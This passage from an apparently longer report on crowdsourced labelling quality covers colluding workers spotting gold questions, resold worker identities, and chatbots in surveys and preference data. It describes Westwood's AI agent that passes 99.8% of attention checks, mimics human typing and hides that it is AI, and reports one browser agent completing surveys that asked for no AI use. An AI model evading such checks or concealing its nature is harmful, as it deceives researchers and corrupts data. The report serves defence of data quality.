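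### When raters recognise the gold questions

Hidden questions work only while raters can't tell them apart from ordinary items. Organisers have few gold questions and reuse them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that cooperating workers can exploit this reuse to identify the gold questions.

Organisers find it hard to avoid showing each gold question far more often than an ordinary comparison. Suppose 6,400 raters each see 20 gold questions from a pool of 1,000. Each gold question is then shown 128 times on average, while an ordinary comparison goes to three to five people. To show each gold question only five times, the organiser would need 25,600 of them, which would take more than 2,100 hours to write at five minutes each.

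The same researchers used data from a real crowdsourcing platform to test a system for sharing such information. *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2019) reports that the most common countermeasures were ineffective in practice. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020) adds that randomising the gold questions or generating them by program did not reliably prevent the attack. Damaged copies made by software, like those in the translation experiments, may therefore be easier to recognise than they seem.

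In that last study, the workers spent more time on the questions that the system flagged as gold but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. They knew they were taking part in an experiment on the system, or at least had chosen to use it, so people who share answers purely for money might behave differently. Even if the labels improve, the organiser will overestimate each rater's accuracy, which matters if that estimate also sets the rater's weight.

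The hotline limits reuse of gold calls by treating every call that trusted staff have fully processed as a possible gold call, so the pool grows without extra work. Repeat items avoid the problem because they have no answer key for raters to share.

Another approach is to mark the gold questions openly. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested this, with feedback, in a task where workers outlined objects in pictures. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than doing only one of these, and adding warnings and bonuses helped further. Visible questions can teach and motivate raters, but they can't show how carefully someone works when nobody is checking. Bonuses give raters a reason to ease off once safely above the pass mark, as Liu and colleagues predicted.

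### When the person who passed is not the one rating

A qualification test is a poor guide to the quality of later labels if someone else does the work. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker identities, and groups that exchanged advice on getting into paid surveys.

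Commercial AI training programmes have reportedly had similar trouble. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to internal documents and former contractors, people without the required degrees submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. Many were paid, and some who were caught returned by using software to disguise their location. Managers responded by barring contributors from whole countries, which would also have excluded honest workers. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

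Hidden controls spread through the work could catch a careless replacement, but they are less useful against one that is good at passing checks, such as a chatbot.

### Chatbots that pass the checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI system that fills in surveys on its own. It has a fixed age, education and income, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. One question told people to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the system typed 17 every time. It also adjusted its answers to its role, naming 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when playing someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% when playing someone who had not finished high school.

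These results show what is possible but don't measure how often it happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that a person sends to a single survey, and agents that maintain an account on a managed panel on their own. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that panels can detect false accounts from their history and devices. They also object that he withheld his code. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply.

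Measurements so far suggest that fully automated respondents are rare outside MTurk. In the ten-platform comparison, they accounted for 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. Most of the detected ones behaved more like old-fashioned scripts than like language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms mattered several times more than automation did.

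People who get help from chatbots are more common. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* recorded keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they had apparently not typed themselves, despite measures to discourage this. The researchers estimate that this would shrink measured effects by 10% and raise the required sample size by up to 30%. If those participants had answered at random, the formula above would give a 9% reduction in effects and a 21% increase in sample size.

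The same participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, yet answered questionnaires less consistently. A qualifying test of knowledge or writing would therefore have favoured them, and Anthropic's original method of looking for good writers would be especially vulnerable to this.

For preference labels, raters who use a chatbot can do more damage than raters who guess. Suppose careful raters choose answer A over answer B 45% of the time, but a popular chatbot always chooses A. If a fifth of the raters submit the chatbot's choice, A wins 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 100%, or 56% of the comparisons. Random guessing could only have moved the result towards 50%. Gold questions chosen by a reward model may favour the raters who use the chatbot.

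### Which countermeasures work

Xu and Malkin tried several measures in July and August 2025, on surveys about drones and privacy. Each version had about 50 participants, all with approval rates above 98%:

| Platform and version | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|
| Prolific, five minutes | 8% |
| Prolific, ten minutes | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 0% |
| MTurk, five minutes | 83.7% |
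| MTurk, with copying and pasting disabled | At least 27.5% |

The platform made by far the largest difference, and a high approval rate did not guarantee human answers. On Prolific, the fall from 8% to zero represents only four people and could easily be chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk probably reduced AI use, but 29.4% of the answers in that version were irrelevant or as short as "yes". The researchers concluded that the ban had not improved the data and recommended recording pasted text rather than blocking it. All these figures are estimates, because nobody knows for certain who used AI.

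Some traditional checks still worked. Only 67.4% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though the leading chatbots answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Suspected users also took longer on average, so a minimum completion time would have missed many of them.

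In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three AI agents that can operate a web browser. Gemini refused to fill in the survey in all 90 attempts. When the survey included a request not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30. The agents disclosed that they were AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. A plain question about AI use is therefore worth including, but Westwood's system shows that instructions can make a model hide that it is AI, and newer agents may behave differently.

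Prolific sells a detector for such agents. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, says it was 100% accurate in the company's own tests, which used 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Even with no false alarms among 124 people, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. At that rate, if 1% of 1,000 respondents were AI agents, the detector could flag 24 people along with the ten agents. Westwood points out that outside researchers can't test the tool.

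These studies mostly detect AI use from written answers, but a rater who compares two chatbot answers may only click a button. The rater could paste both answers into another chatbot and click its choice, leaving the organiser no text to examine. The survey figures therefore don't show how common this is in preference labelling. Asking for a short written reason and recording how the rater types it would provide some evidence, but each label would take longer and raters would have less privacy.

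A complete ban on AI may not suit every task. Language models and web search can help annotators check facts, and the guidelines for the human annotators of *Skywork-Reward-V2* covered the use of both. But if the developer wants to know which answer a person prefers, the person has to choose before seeing an AI's opinion. The *PrivacyAlign* software makes annotators mark privacy leaks, choose an answer and explain their choice before it shows them an AI-written comparison. They can then correct anything they missed. If the organiser keeps both versions, they have a record of the rater's own judgment and can see from the changes how far the AI influenced it.
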